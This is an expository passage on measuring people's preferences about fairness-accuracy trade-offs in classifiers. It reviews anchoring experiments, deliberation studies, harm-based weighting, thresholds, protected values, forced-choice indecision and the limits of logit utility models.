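Even if practice makes answers consistent, the level at which they settle may be arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) played an unpleasant 30-second sound to 132 people, mostly students. They asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked another group the same question about 50 cents, and mentioned no price to a third. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, giving three answers for each length. The payments and the sounds were real.

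People asked for more money for longer sounds, with averages of 28 cents for the shortest, 49 for the middle one and 66 for the longest. Yet the group that had started with 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents across all the sounds, compared with 40 in the group that had started with 10 cents. The gap between the groups showed no sign of narrowing over the nine answers.

The amount of money a person wants for a minute of noise is a trade-off ratio. The first question had raised this ratio by half, and it stayed at the higher level. A researcher who looked at only one group would have seen sensible, steady answers and no sign that they depended on an arbitrary number. Ariely and colleagues propose that people treat their first decision as a precedent and make later ones consistent with it.

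Further experiments support this explanation. Forty-four students priced three different sounds, each after a question with a different suggested price. For the last sound, students whose first suggested price was 90 cents and whose latest was 10 cents asked for 63 cents, while those who started with 10 cents and had just seen 90 asked for 45. The first suggestion therefore had more influence than the latest one. In another experiment, the order of the questions alone changed the answers. Students asked for $3.78 for a 100-second sound if it came first, and $2.01 if they had already priced two longer ones.

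Some preferences did not depend on the anchor, the arbitrary number people considered first. In one experiment, 55 business students were first asked whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Students with the highest fifth of numbers then offered $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those with the lowest fifth offered $16. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they knew which of the two similar goods was better even though they did not know what either was worth in money.

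People could be in the same position with classifiers. They may reliably prefer higher accuracy to lower and a small gap to a large one, without having settled how much accuracy they would give up for a narrower gap. They would then look very consistent when one classifier is better on both measures, but the trade-off ratio the developer needs might depend on the first example they saw.

Later research suggests that the effect is usually smaller than in the original experiments. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, tried to replicate one of those experiments and urged caution about initial findings. In a blog post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found a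 moderate effect overall, smaller than in the early ones. Using real payments made no clear difference to its size. Non-random anchors had more influence, perhaps because people took them as information. An opening example in a classifier survey would not look random either. But these studies concern prices, so they don't show how large the effect on fairness weights would be.

### A stable answer can measure the wrong thing

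A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is meant to. Retests check only reliability. For example, a person who always picks the more accurate classifier will choose A over B and A over C in every session, so their agreement rate will be 100%. The trade-off ratio estimated from these choices will be below 0.6, and possibly zero.

A person who ignores gaps between groups when choosing a classifier may believe that those gaps do not matter. Or they may care a great deal about equal treatment but not understand the phrase "gap in true positive rates", and so choose by the one number they recognise. They would give the same answers in both cases, however many times the researcher repeated the survey.

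One check is to describe the same classifiers in another way. The researcher could explain that A accepts 94 of every 100 qualified applicants from one group and 82 from the other, while C accepts 92 and 90. If the person switches to C, their earlier answers probably did not express a view about the gap between the groups. They may also have had no view until the new description prompted one.

People may judge a fairness metric without understanding it. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) explained fairness rules to members of the public and tested whether they could apply them. People with more education understood the rules better. The version of equal opportunity based on false negative rates was significantly harder to understand than the other rules. People who understood a rule less well also tended to be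 less negative about it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some people might stop approving of a fairness metric once they understand what it requires.

In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) showed predictions to 80 crowdworkers either as text or as a scatterplot. The format significantly changed how fair the crowdworkers considered the predictions. Two surveys that present the same classifiers in different formats could therefore produce different results, even if each produces consistent results when repeated.

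### What happens when people learn about the metrics

If people lack settled views because the metrics are new to them, explaining the metrics first might help. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) tried this with 18 people who had no background in AI but could be subject to automated credit decisions. In an hour-long individual session, each person used an interactive tool that explained eight metrics with definitions, charts and example applicants, and then ranked their top three.

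Seven of the 18 put conditional statistical parity first. This metric compares groups' rates of favourable decisions, but only among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as employment or savings. Most of the others preferred metrics about individuals. Nobody put demographic parity first, although Srivastava and colleagues found that it fitted the answers of most crowdworkers in their survey. The people and scenarios differed, so the two results are not directly comparable. Srivastava and colleagues also didn't include conditional statistical parity in their list of criteria, so people who would have preferred it might have been matched to demographic parity as the nearest option.

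The researchers then formed three teams of people with different preferences and asked each team to agree on a metric. Seventeen of the 18 people took part. Every team combined conditional statistical parity with at least one metric about individuals, but the teams reached agreement in different ways.

- The first team voted to narrow the options and then split evenly between two metrics. After discussing them, it decided to apply conditional statistical parity first and use counterfactual fairness when someone complained. Counterfactual fairness requires the same decision for a person if only their age, gender or another protected feature were different.
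- In the second team, everyone explained their ranking, and nobody changed their first choices after hearing the others. Since the team accepted only unanimous decisions, it settled on a combination.
- In the third team, two people led a debate. One of them persuaded the group to put counterfactual fairness first, the reverse of the order in the other teams.

Some people learned from the discussion. One member of the first team had not fully appreciated on their own how hard it would be to explain which applicants count as similar. But a team can agree without anyone's preference changing, as the second team did. To measure a change, the researchers would have needed to ask each person for a private ranking after the discussion and again some weeks later.

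Agreement within a group also doesn't show that it has found the right answer. In one of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, groups of six to eight students bid against one another to listen to unpleasant sounds for money. Bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started with different suggested prices stayed far apart. If deliberation works similarly, a team's final weights may depend on who spoke first. Researchers could test this by giving several similar teams different opening speakers.

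Luo and colleagues recorded changes within a single session in their later study of 26 people. Participants ranked the features they wanted to protect, such as gender or age, chose a fairness metric for each, and could then revise their ranking. Ten revised it, eight of them by moving just one feature, usually among their top three. The most common reason was that a feature seemed less relevant to credit decisions than they had first thought.

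These changes look like the result of reflection, but some of the ten might have made a change simply because they had the opportunity. The researchers invited everyone to reconsider after reminding them that metrics can conflict, and the study had no comparison group that revised its ranking without first working through the metrics. The study also shows how much effort an informed answer takes. Sessions lasted nearly two hours, far longer than a typical online survey allows, and nine people still said that understanding the metrics and terms had taken considerable time and effort.

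Twenty of the 26 chose different metrics for different features. This could be mistaken for a change of mind. If the first session of a survey described gaps between men and women and the retest described gaps between age groups, a person with stable preferences could still give different weights in the two sessions.

For a University of Pennsylvania project, *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Hsiao, Roth and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which participants set a risk threshold instead of comparing metrics. As participants move the threshold, they see how the competing fairness metrics change. The researchers want to learn which settings people consider fair, among those where no metric can improve without another getting worse, and whether the tool's design affects that judgement. The abstract contains no results.

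Such a tool shows people the trade-offs and spares them from comparing a long series of pairs. It may also influence their choices in new ways. For instance, people might stay close to the threshold's starting position, as they stayed close to the first price in the noise experiments. Researchers could test this by starting the threshold at a random position for each person.

### Which answers should count?

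If weights can form or change during a survey, a researcher has to decide which answers to use. Early answers have the advantage of coming before the rest of the questionnaire can influence them. They also resemble the reactions of people who will hear about a classifier without studying it, so they may best predict the public's first response. In environmental economics, guidelines endorsed by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration favour a single yes-or-no question about one price. But people understand the least when they give their first answers, and Ariely and colleagues' experiments suggest that these answers are the most sensitive to an arbitrary starting point.

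Brouwer cites work by Bateman and colleagues, who argue that the last answer in a series is the most reliable because people have had practice by then. This is convincing if people are discovering a preference they already had. But if they are only staying consistent with their first answer, anything arbitrary in that answer carries over to the last one. They may also be tired by then.

Deliberated answers are attractive because people can give reasons for them. Slovic describes a proposal by Gregory, Lichtenstein and himself that survey designers should work as architects, "not as archaeologists", and help people build a defensible statement of what they value. Such a statement may be more useful than a quick reaction to a developer choosing how to trade accuracy against a gap between groups. But people who have spent hours on fairness metrics no longer resemble the public they came from,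 and a confident speaker can sway a small group. Slovic reports a similar concern from the philosopher Douglas MacLean, that if a doctor's explanation helps to create a patient's preference, the doctor has to take care not to dominate.

Whichever answers a researcher uses, some reasons for a change seem better than others. Most people would call it an improvement if someone gave the gap less weight after learning that an employer can close it by rejecting more of the qualified applicants from the favoured group, but hardly anyone would say the same if the weight fell because the person was tired and read only the first line of each table.

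Choice data alone cannot distinguish these two people. Suppose both have a trade-off ratio of 2 in the first half of a survey and 1 in the second, so that A overtakes B. They could give identical answers to every question. A logit model uses only the classifiers and the answers, so it would estimate the same weights and the same change for both. The same uncertainty applies to the kidney study participants who came to rely more on one feature.

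Researchers can narrow down the cause by varying the survey at random or adding other questions.

| Possible cause of the change | What the researcher could do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Start a second session when people are rested | The ratio returns to its earlier value, then falls again |
| Layout | Vary which metric comes first in the table | The metric at the top gets more weight |
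| An arbitrary starting point | Give groups different opening examples | The groups' ratios remain apart |
| Better understanding | Explain the metrics to half the people before they start, and test comprehension | The informed half start near the ratio that the others reach later |
| An argument | Show half the people the argument, then ask for reasons | Those who saw it change more, and can explain why |

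Asking people to resolve contradictions in their answers has limited use, because they can resolve every one and still be consistent around an arbitrary level. In the noise experiment with 132 people, the computer checked each price with two follow-up questions and prompted people to reconsider if their answers conflicted. The first suggested price still affected the prices they gave.

When an explanation changes people's weights, the change may depend on how the researcher wrote it. One accurate account of the gap could emphasise qualified applicants who lose a job, and another the extra errors an employer has to accept to close it. A researcher could ask supporters of each position to write an explanation, then show participants both in random order. If their weights end up the same in either order, there is a good case for using them. If the weights still depend on which explanation came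 first, people have not settled the trade-off, even if each person gives the same answers a month later.

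## Fairness judgements that a weighted sum of metrics cannot represent

A person whose values stay the same can still produce different weights in two surveys, because those values may depend on things that a weighted sum of metrics leaves out. The person may judge classifiers by how many people they harm, follow a legal threshold, or want different things from a hiring tool and a medical test. Repeating the same questions may not reveal this, since the person may answer every repeated pair the same way.

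### Harm per person and weight per metric

Suppose a person thinks that every wrongly rejected qualified applicant suffers a fixed harm, c. The total harm in a group is then

c × group size × base rate × false negative rate,

where the base rate is the share of the group that is qualified. Everything in front of the false negative rate acts as its weight. In a group of 200 with a base rate of 0.3, there are 60 qualified applicants, so each percentage point of the false negative rate stands for 0.6 of a person. If the base rate falls to 0.1, there are 20 qualified applicants and each point stands for 0.2 of a person. The weight has fallen to a third, although c has not changed.

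The trade-off ratio can fall further because the number of unqualified applicants rises at the same time. Suppose the person considers a wrong rejection three times as bad as a wrong acceptance, and a new classifier lowers the false negative rate by 10 points but raises the false positive rate by 10 points.

| Base rate | Fewer wrong rejections | More wrong acceptances | Change in harm | Choice |
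|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 14 | −18 + 14 = −4 | New classifier |
| 0.1 | 2 | 18 | −6 + 18 = +12 | Old classifier |

The ratio of the weight on the false negative rate to the weight on the false positive rate falls from 1.29 to 0.33. The change in error rates is the same in both rows, so no fixed weights on those rates could produce both choices.

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) defines both performance and fairness using values of this kind. It gives the decision maker a utility for each combination of decision and outcome, such as rejecting a qualified applicant, and weights it by how often that combination occurs. Accuracy is the special case in which every correct decision is worth the same and every error is worth nothing. The people subject to the decisions have utilities of the same form, and fairness is judged by comparing these utilities between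 groups. An egalitarian adds up the differences between groups, while a Rawlsian (after the philosopher John Rawls) looks only at the worst-off group.

By this standard, a classifier with no gap in true positive rates can still be unequal. Among the employer's 400 applicants, half of group 1 and a quarter of group 2 are qualified. If the classifier accepts 90% of the qualified people in each group, and each qualified person accepted gains one unit of benefit, the average benefit per applicant is 0.45 in group 1 and 0.225 in group 2.

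In an example with German lending data, Gupta and colleagues found that the rules with the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity were often not the best when judged by utilities. How much utility the lender lost also depended heavily on how fairness was defined. With a separate threshold for each group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility while satisfying the Rawlsian aim, but less than 75% if it closed the egalitarian gap. However, the researchers chose the utilities themselves, so their results don't show that people judge classifiers this way.

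If every question in a survey concerns the same population, a person who counts harms will look just like a person with fixed weights on error rates, because the harm counter's weights change only when the base rate does. If the survey doesn't mention a base rate, they may have to guess one, and a different guess at the retest could change their answers. A researcher can easily fix this by showing the numbers of people affected, as a confusion matrix does, and estimating a weight per person instead of per percentage point. Showing the same error rates in two populations with different base rates would reveal whether someone is weighing error rates or numbers of people harmed.

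### Domains, stakes and causes

People may also want different trade-offs in different settings. In a short survey accompanying their main experiment, Srivastava and colleagues asked which of three algorithms was most morally desirable.

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

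Participants favoured accuracy more when the algorithm would predict skin cancer than when it would predict flu severity, and more when it would affect jail time than bail. In a weighted sum of overall accuracy and the gap, algorithm 1 ranks first if the trade-off ratio is below 0.375, and algorithm 3 ranks first if it is above 2.5. Anyone who preferred algorithm 3 for flu and algorithm 1 for cancer would therefore need a ratio at least 6.7 times as high for flu as for cancer.

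Differences in domain can't explain every disagreement between surveys. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, had 502 crowdworkers compare two models for granting bail. When one model equalised false positive rates between black and white defendants and the other equalised accuracy, 54% to 57% preferred the first and 15% to 18% the second. When the alternative was equal chances of bail, people again favoured equal false positive rates, but only if white defendants were the disadvantaged group. Yet demographic parity, which requires equal chances, fitted most answers in Srivastava and colleagues' crime scenario. Both studies were about criminal justice, so the difference more likely comes from the questions or the display. Srivastava and colleagues showed people ten individual cases and asked which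 algorithm was more discriminatory, while Harrison, Hanson and colleagues showed bar charts and asked which model people preferred.

Better evidence would come from asking the same people about several domains. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 4,000 people in China, France, Japan and the United States, and analysed responses from the 1,533 who answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly. Each person chose the most suitable of four fairness criteria for hiring, for a student art award and for an employee award. Only 30% to 40% chose the same criterion all three times, depending on the country.

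Random variation in people's choices could produce almost the same result. If everyone had one favourite criterion for all three scenarios, and picked it 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, 35% of people would choose the same criterion three times and 13% would choose three different ones. The French figures were 35% and 15%. Since nobody judged the same scenario twice, the survey cannot separate random variation from a real effect of the scenario. The questionnaire may have added to the variation, because the published English version uses the same sentence to define equal selection rates and equal numbers.

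In *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?* (2024), Haider, Clifton and Yin tested whether fairness preferences vary by domain. They assigned each of 213 people to judge models for intensive care, face recognition on medical devices or detecting fraudulent rent payments, and expected people to want equal rates of whichever error seemed most serious. Participants saw different risks in the three settings, but their fairness preferences did not differ significantly, except within certain subgroups. With about 70 people per setting, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Stakes are also partly a matter of opinion. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) included a preliminary study with 199 people to avoid relying only on the researchers' own classification of tasks.

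Fairness judgements can also depend on the cause of a gap. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) described cancer prediction systems to 85 people, most of whom had some knowledge of machine learning. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three joint models. One was 88% accurate for both races, one was 83% accurate for both, and one was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

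Any weighted sum that rewards accuracy and penalises gaps ranks the first of these models above the third. The first is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. But when the separately trained models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the joint model that kept the difference. Its lead over the first model was modest, with p-values below 0.1 in three of four comparisons. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy.

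Tong and colleagues suggest that participants took the separate models as a baseline and saw the gap as a sign that one group's cancers were harder to predict. The results on training data fit this, because participants more clearly preferred keeping the gap when the group with less data had the higher accuracy, and a shortage of data therefore could not explain the difference. Participants may also have doubted that any real model could be 88% accurate for Race B. They were rating fairness, and might have chosen the first model if asked which one a hospital should use.

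This study can't show how stable such judgements are, because the researchers used the two repeated scenarios to exclude people whose ratings differed by more than 1.5 points on average on a seven-point scale. Only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey passed all the checks.

This kind of dependence means that the weight on a gap, as estimated from choice data, varies with the domain or the cause of the gap and can even change sign. A researcher can check for this by estimating separate weights for each domain or cause and comparing the trade-off ratios.

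### Thresholds and priority rules

Someone who knows the four-fifths rule might insist on a disparate impact of at least 0.8. If both classifiers pass, or both fail, they choose the more accurate one. Suppose they also make a choice that breaks this rule by mistake on 10% of questions.

A survey could use two kinds of classifier pairs to measure how a person weighs accuracy against disparate impact. In the first, the classifiers have equal disparate impact but one is four points more accurate, so the person picks that one 90% of the time. In the second, one classifier is four points more accurate and the other has a disparate impact 0.10 higher. The logit model uses only these differences, so it treats all pairs of the second kind as identical. The person distinguishes between them because they care whether each classifier's disparate impact is above or below 0.8.

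| Values of disparate impact in the second kind of pair | Pairs on both sides of 0.8 | Chooses the higher disparate impact | Accuracy the person seems willing to give up for 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95, 0.90 and 1.00 | None | 10% | 0 points |
| 0.50 and 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70, and so on up to 0.90 and 1.00 | One in five | 26% | 2.1 points |
| 0.72 and 0.82, 0.75 and 0.85, 0.78 and 0.88 | All | 90% | 8.0 points |

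The last column follows from the logit formula. The first kind of pair gives an accuracy weight of ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 4 = 2.20 ÷ 4 = 0.55 per point. In the middle row, the log odds of choosing the higher disparate impact are ln(0.26 ÷ 0.74) = −1.05. An extra 0.10 of disparate impact is therefore worth 2.20 − 1.05 = 1.15, or 2.1 points of accuracy. The three surveys give very different weights for the same person, even though that person follows the same rule throughout.

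A retest of any of these surveys would find the same weights, apart from sampling error, but the agreement rate could still reveal the problem. The person repeats 82% of their answers, whereas the logit model for the middle survey predicts that they would repeat only 62% on the second kind of pair. If people repeat their answers much more often than their estimated weights imply, and not because they remember them, the formula is probably missing something they use.

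A model can include a threshold by adding a term for whether each classifier reaches 0.8. This works if the survey has pairs on both sides of the threshold and everyone uses the same one. If people set their own thresholds, each one must also be estimated. Luo and colleagues' 18 participants were able to choose thresholds as well as metrics, but the tool included a prompt for a threshold, so we don't know how many would have used one otherwise.

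Some rules that look incompatible with a weighted sum are not. Take a person who judges a classifier only by the lower of the two groups' true positive rates, a version of the Rawlsian rule. With two groups,

lower rate = average of the two rates − half the gap.

A person who judges classifiers by their lowest group rate can be represented exactly by a weighted sum of the average rate and the gap when there are two groups. The trade-off ratio is 0.5, because the average minus half the gap equals the lowest rate. Classifier A has rates of 94% and 82%, so the formula gives 88 − 6 = 82. With three groups, the weighted sum no longer represents this person. Rates of 90%, 90% and 60% have the same average as rates of 100%, 70% and 70%, and the same gap between highest and lowest, so any weighted sum of the two metrics scores them equally. The person prefers the second set because its lowest rate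 is 70% rather than 60%.

People may not apply the same fairness rule to every problem. According to *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), Herreiner and Puppe found in 2007 that people's preferences among principles such as helping the worst-off and avoiding inequality varied across hypothetical distribution problems.

Strict priorities are harder to detect than thresholds. Suppose a person always chooses the classifier with the smaller gap and looks at accuracy only to break ties. If gaps in the survey differ by at least one point and accuracy by at most ten, any weighted sum that weights the gap more than ten times as heavily as accuracy predicts all their answers. It could mispredict their choices only between classifiers outside that range, for example if one were 30 points more accurate and had a gap one point wider.

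### Refusing to trade

A person may follow a strict priority because they think a trade would be wrong whatever the gain. Psychologists use the term "protected values" for things that people refuse to trade, especially for money. In experiments that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend money on saving a child's life or on other hospital needs. Participants judged him more harshly if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved the child. When he had to choose between the lives of two children, they thought better of him for deliberating. Tetlock called the first kind of choice a taboo trade-off and the second a tragic one.

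When choosing between accuracy and a smaller fairness gap, some people may refuse to give up any fairness if accuracy means money for the employer. The same people may accept that both options harm someone if accuracy means fewer mistakes about applicants. If a survey uses only the word "accuracy", respondents have to decide which meaning applies.

The clearest sign of a protected value in fairness surveys is opposition to using race as an input. Harrison and colleagues asked participants to rate a model that used race. Most of those who rated it "not at all fair" objected to the use of race even though the model was equally accurate for both groups. Others said that equal accuracy justified it. The same paper cites research by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which about a fifth of people unconditionally approved of using race, and 42% approved if it made the model more accurate. Some opponents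 would therefore accept the use of race in exchange for accuracy. The rest may have refused on principle or wanted a larger gain in accuracy.

Someone who always picks the classifier with the smaller gap may give that gap a high weight relative to accuracy, or may refuse to accept a larger gap for any gain in accuracy. Their choices on a retest would look the same in either case. To tell the two apart, the researcher could offer a much larger gain in accuracy or ask for reasons. Even someone who refuses the larger gain might accept a small enough increase in the gap. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people often gave up apparently absolute values when the harm to those values was small or unlikely enough.

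Researchers can also ask people for constraints instead of weights. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2021) collected judgements from 43 people about pairs of individuals in the COMPAS data. People could say that a classifier must treat the two alike, that one must do at least as well as the other, or that no constraint applies. An algorithm then looked for the most accurate classifier that respected the answers. The answers did not have to be consistent with one another.

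No useful classifier could satisfy all the constraints exactly, so they became a kind of trade-off again. Suppose a participant says that Ben must do at least as well as Ann, and a classifier accepts Ann with a probability of 80% and Ben with a probability of 50%. With a tolerance of 10 points, the algorithm counts this 30-point gap as a violation of 20 points, and it keeps the average violation below a limit. Someone has to choose the tolerance and the limit. Jung and colleagues found that a small fraction of the constraints caused most of the conflict with accuracy, so a developer could ask people about those again.

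### Forced choices and indecision

Most of these surveys make people choose even if they would rather not. A person may find two classifiers equally good, be unable to compare them, or dislike both. If they then pick at random, the fitted logit model gives the two classifiers equal utility and treats the answers as pure noise.

If A and B are equally good, raising A's accuracy by one point should make A better than B, but if the person can't compare them, the extra point probably won't. Forced choices can hardly detect this difference, because with the running example's weight of 0.10 on accuracy, the improvement would raise the probability of choosing A only from 50% to 52.5%.

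*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested what people do when they can decline to choose. Participants answered 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 62 could answer that a coin flip should decide, while 60 others had to pick a patient.

| Group | Chose the more popular patient | Chose the other patient | Flipped a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
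| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |

If undecided people chose at random when forced, the popular patients would have received about 77% of the votes in the second group, but they received 83%. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin chose the popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to decide.

Forced choices can make indecision look like either noise or a preference. In one of McElfresh and colleagues' examples, two patients who needed a kidney were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other four. Forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. A retest with forced choices would show high agreement on this pair, and a logit model would infer a strong preference, even though most participants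 didn't think the difference should decide who got the kidney. A tiny difference in accuracy between two classifiers might have the same effect.

In a second study, two groups of 132 people each judged 40 pairs of patients, and the researchers compared several explanations of indecision. Some people might flip a coin when the patients are nearly equal, others when both seem deserving, and others when neither patient is better on every feature. Among the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, the first explanation fitted best for 29, the second for 22, a neural network for 30, and a standard logit model for only five.

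The indecision models also seemed to do better among people who had to choose, but this may be because the search limited each weight to between −1 and 1. The two indecision models that clearly beat the logit model use the utility difference twice, which lets them represent people who answer with half as much noise within that limit. Two others use the difference once and fitted about as well as the logit model. A fairer comparison would let the logit weights take any value.

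A survey can offer "no preference", "cannot decide" and "neither" as separate answers. "Neither" matters because a choice between two classifiers can't reveal whether a person wants a classifier at all. In Harrison and colleagues' study, between 58% and 81% of participants preferred a human judge to both models in eight of the twelve comparisons. The highest figure came from a comparison in which most people had also stated a preference between the two models. Interviews can help explain such answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) set two patient features that each participant had called relevant against each other in a pair, and asked for the reasoning behind the choice.

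### Cycles and the rest of the shortlist

A weighted sum always produces a ranking, so if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X must be better than Z. Some simple rules break this. For example, a person who chooses the classifier with the smaller gap when the gaps differ by more than five points, and the more accurate one otherwise, can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap |
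|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 12 |
| Y | 87 | 8 |
| Z | 84 | 4 |

They choose classifier X over Y and Y over Z because the gaps in each pair differ by only four points, but they choose Z over X because those gaps differ by eight. No weighted sum can represent all three choices, since the first two require a trade-off ratio below 0.75 and the third requires a ratio above 0.75.

If the person answers each pair equally often, the best-fitting logit model gives every choice a probability of 50%. It therefore predicts 50% agreement at a retest, although the person never changes an answer and the actual agreement would be 100%.

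Amos Tversky produced cycles of this kind in 1969 with gambles whose odds of winning improved slightly as the prize got smaller. People tended to choose the larger prize when the odds were close and the better chance of winning when the odds were far apart. He chose his eight subjects from 18 volunteers because they seemed likely to behave this way, so the experiment shows that cycles can happen but not how common they are.

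In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that researchers had often seen cycles where there were none. Suppose a person's ranking is always consistent but changes between answers. It is X, Y, Z a third of the time, Y, Z, X a third of the time, and Z, X, Y a third of the time. The person chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two thirds of the time each, so the majority answers form a cycle even though no single ranking does. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of these three choices, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. Most of the data the three researchers examined, including Tversky's, were compatible with rankings that vary.

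Letting a person's ranking vary between answers allows more patterns of choice than letting only their weights vary. For the three classifiers above, a weight ratio below 0.75 gives the order X, Y, Z and a ratio above it gives Z, Y, X. No mixture of these two orders produces a majority cycle. If repeated answers showed such a cycle, the person could not be using only a weighted sum of accuracy and the gap, even if their preferences were transitive each time they answered.

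Comparisons of two classifiers also can't show how a longer shortlist affects people. In the running example, the person chooses C over A 80% of the time, and adding B should lower C's share to 62%. But B is plainly worse than C, and seeing it may make C look better. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found in 1982 that adding an inferior option could raise the share of people who chose the better one. If C's share rose above 80%, no random utility model with fixed utilities could explain it, because in such a model a new option can't raise another option's share. Later experiments found this effect mainly when people compared options by numbers, which is how a table of metrics presents classifiers.

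### What a richer model costs

Defenders of random utility models can answer many of these objections by extending the weighted sum, which is only the most common form of utility. They can add thresholds, interactions between metrics, different weights for each context, or latent classes, which are groups of people with different weights. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that mixed logit models can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired, given suitable variables. Most of the failures above therefore refute only a particular formula for utility, and a better one would often work.

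Most repairs require more weights, though. The table assumes a survey with five metrics, which needs five weights in the simplest model.

| Problem | Repair | Numbers to estimate | Can they be used in a new setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People count harms | Numbers of wrong rejections and acceptances in two groups | 4 | Yes, if the base rates are known and the harms are similar |
| Three domains | Separate weights for each | 15 | Only in those domains |
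| Thresholds | A step and a cut-off for each metric | 15 | If people keep the same cut-offs |
| One metric matters more when another is bad | An interaction for every pair of metrics | 15 | Risky outside the range shown |
| Three types of people | Three sets of weights and the size of each class | 17 | If the mix of people is similar |

Twenty choices are far too few to estimate 15 weights. If people answered all 20 questions by tossing a coin, Cover's theorem implies that 15 weights could perfectly fit the answers of 99% of them, compared with about 8% for seven weights. A good fit with 15 weights would therefore be no evidence that the model describes how anyone decides. Researchers would need many more choices from each person, or would have to pool people's answers.

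Extra weights also make it harder to detect change at a retest. With five weights, the likelihood ratio test for a common set of weights has a 5% threshold of 9.5. With 15 weights the threshold is 23.7, so a change in only one weight has to be much larger to be detected. A researcher who adds terms until the model fits may conclude that the weights are stable only because the test has little power.

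Context-specific weights also don't extend to new contexts. A model with one set of weights for hiring and another for medical tests may describe both well, but it provides no weights for loans. Weights per person harmed are more promising here because they imply how the weight on an error rate should change with the base rate. A researcher could test this by using questions with base rates of 0.3 and 0.2 to estimate how much harm someone assigns to each error, then using those estimates to predict the same person's choices at 0.1.
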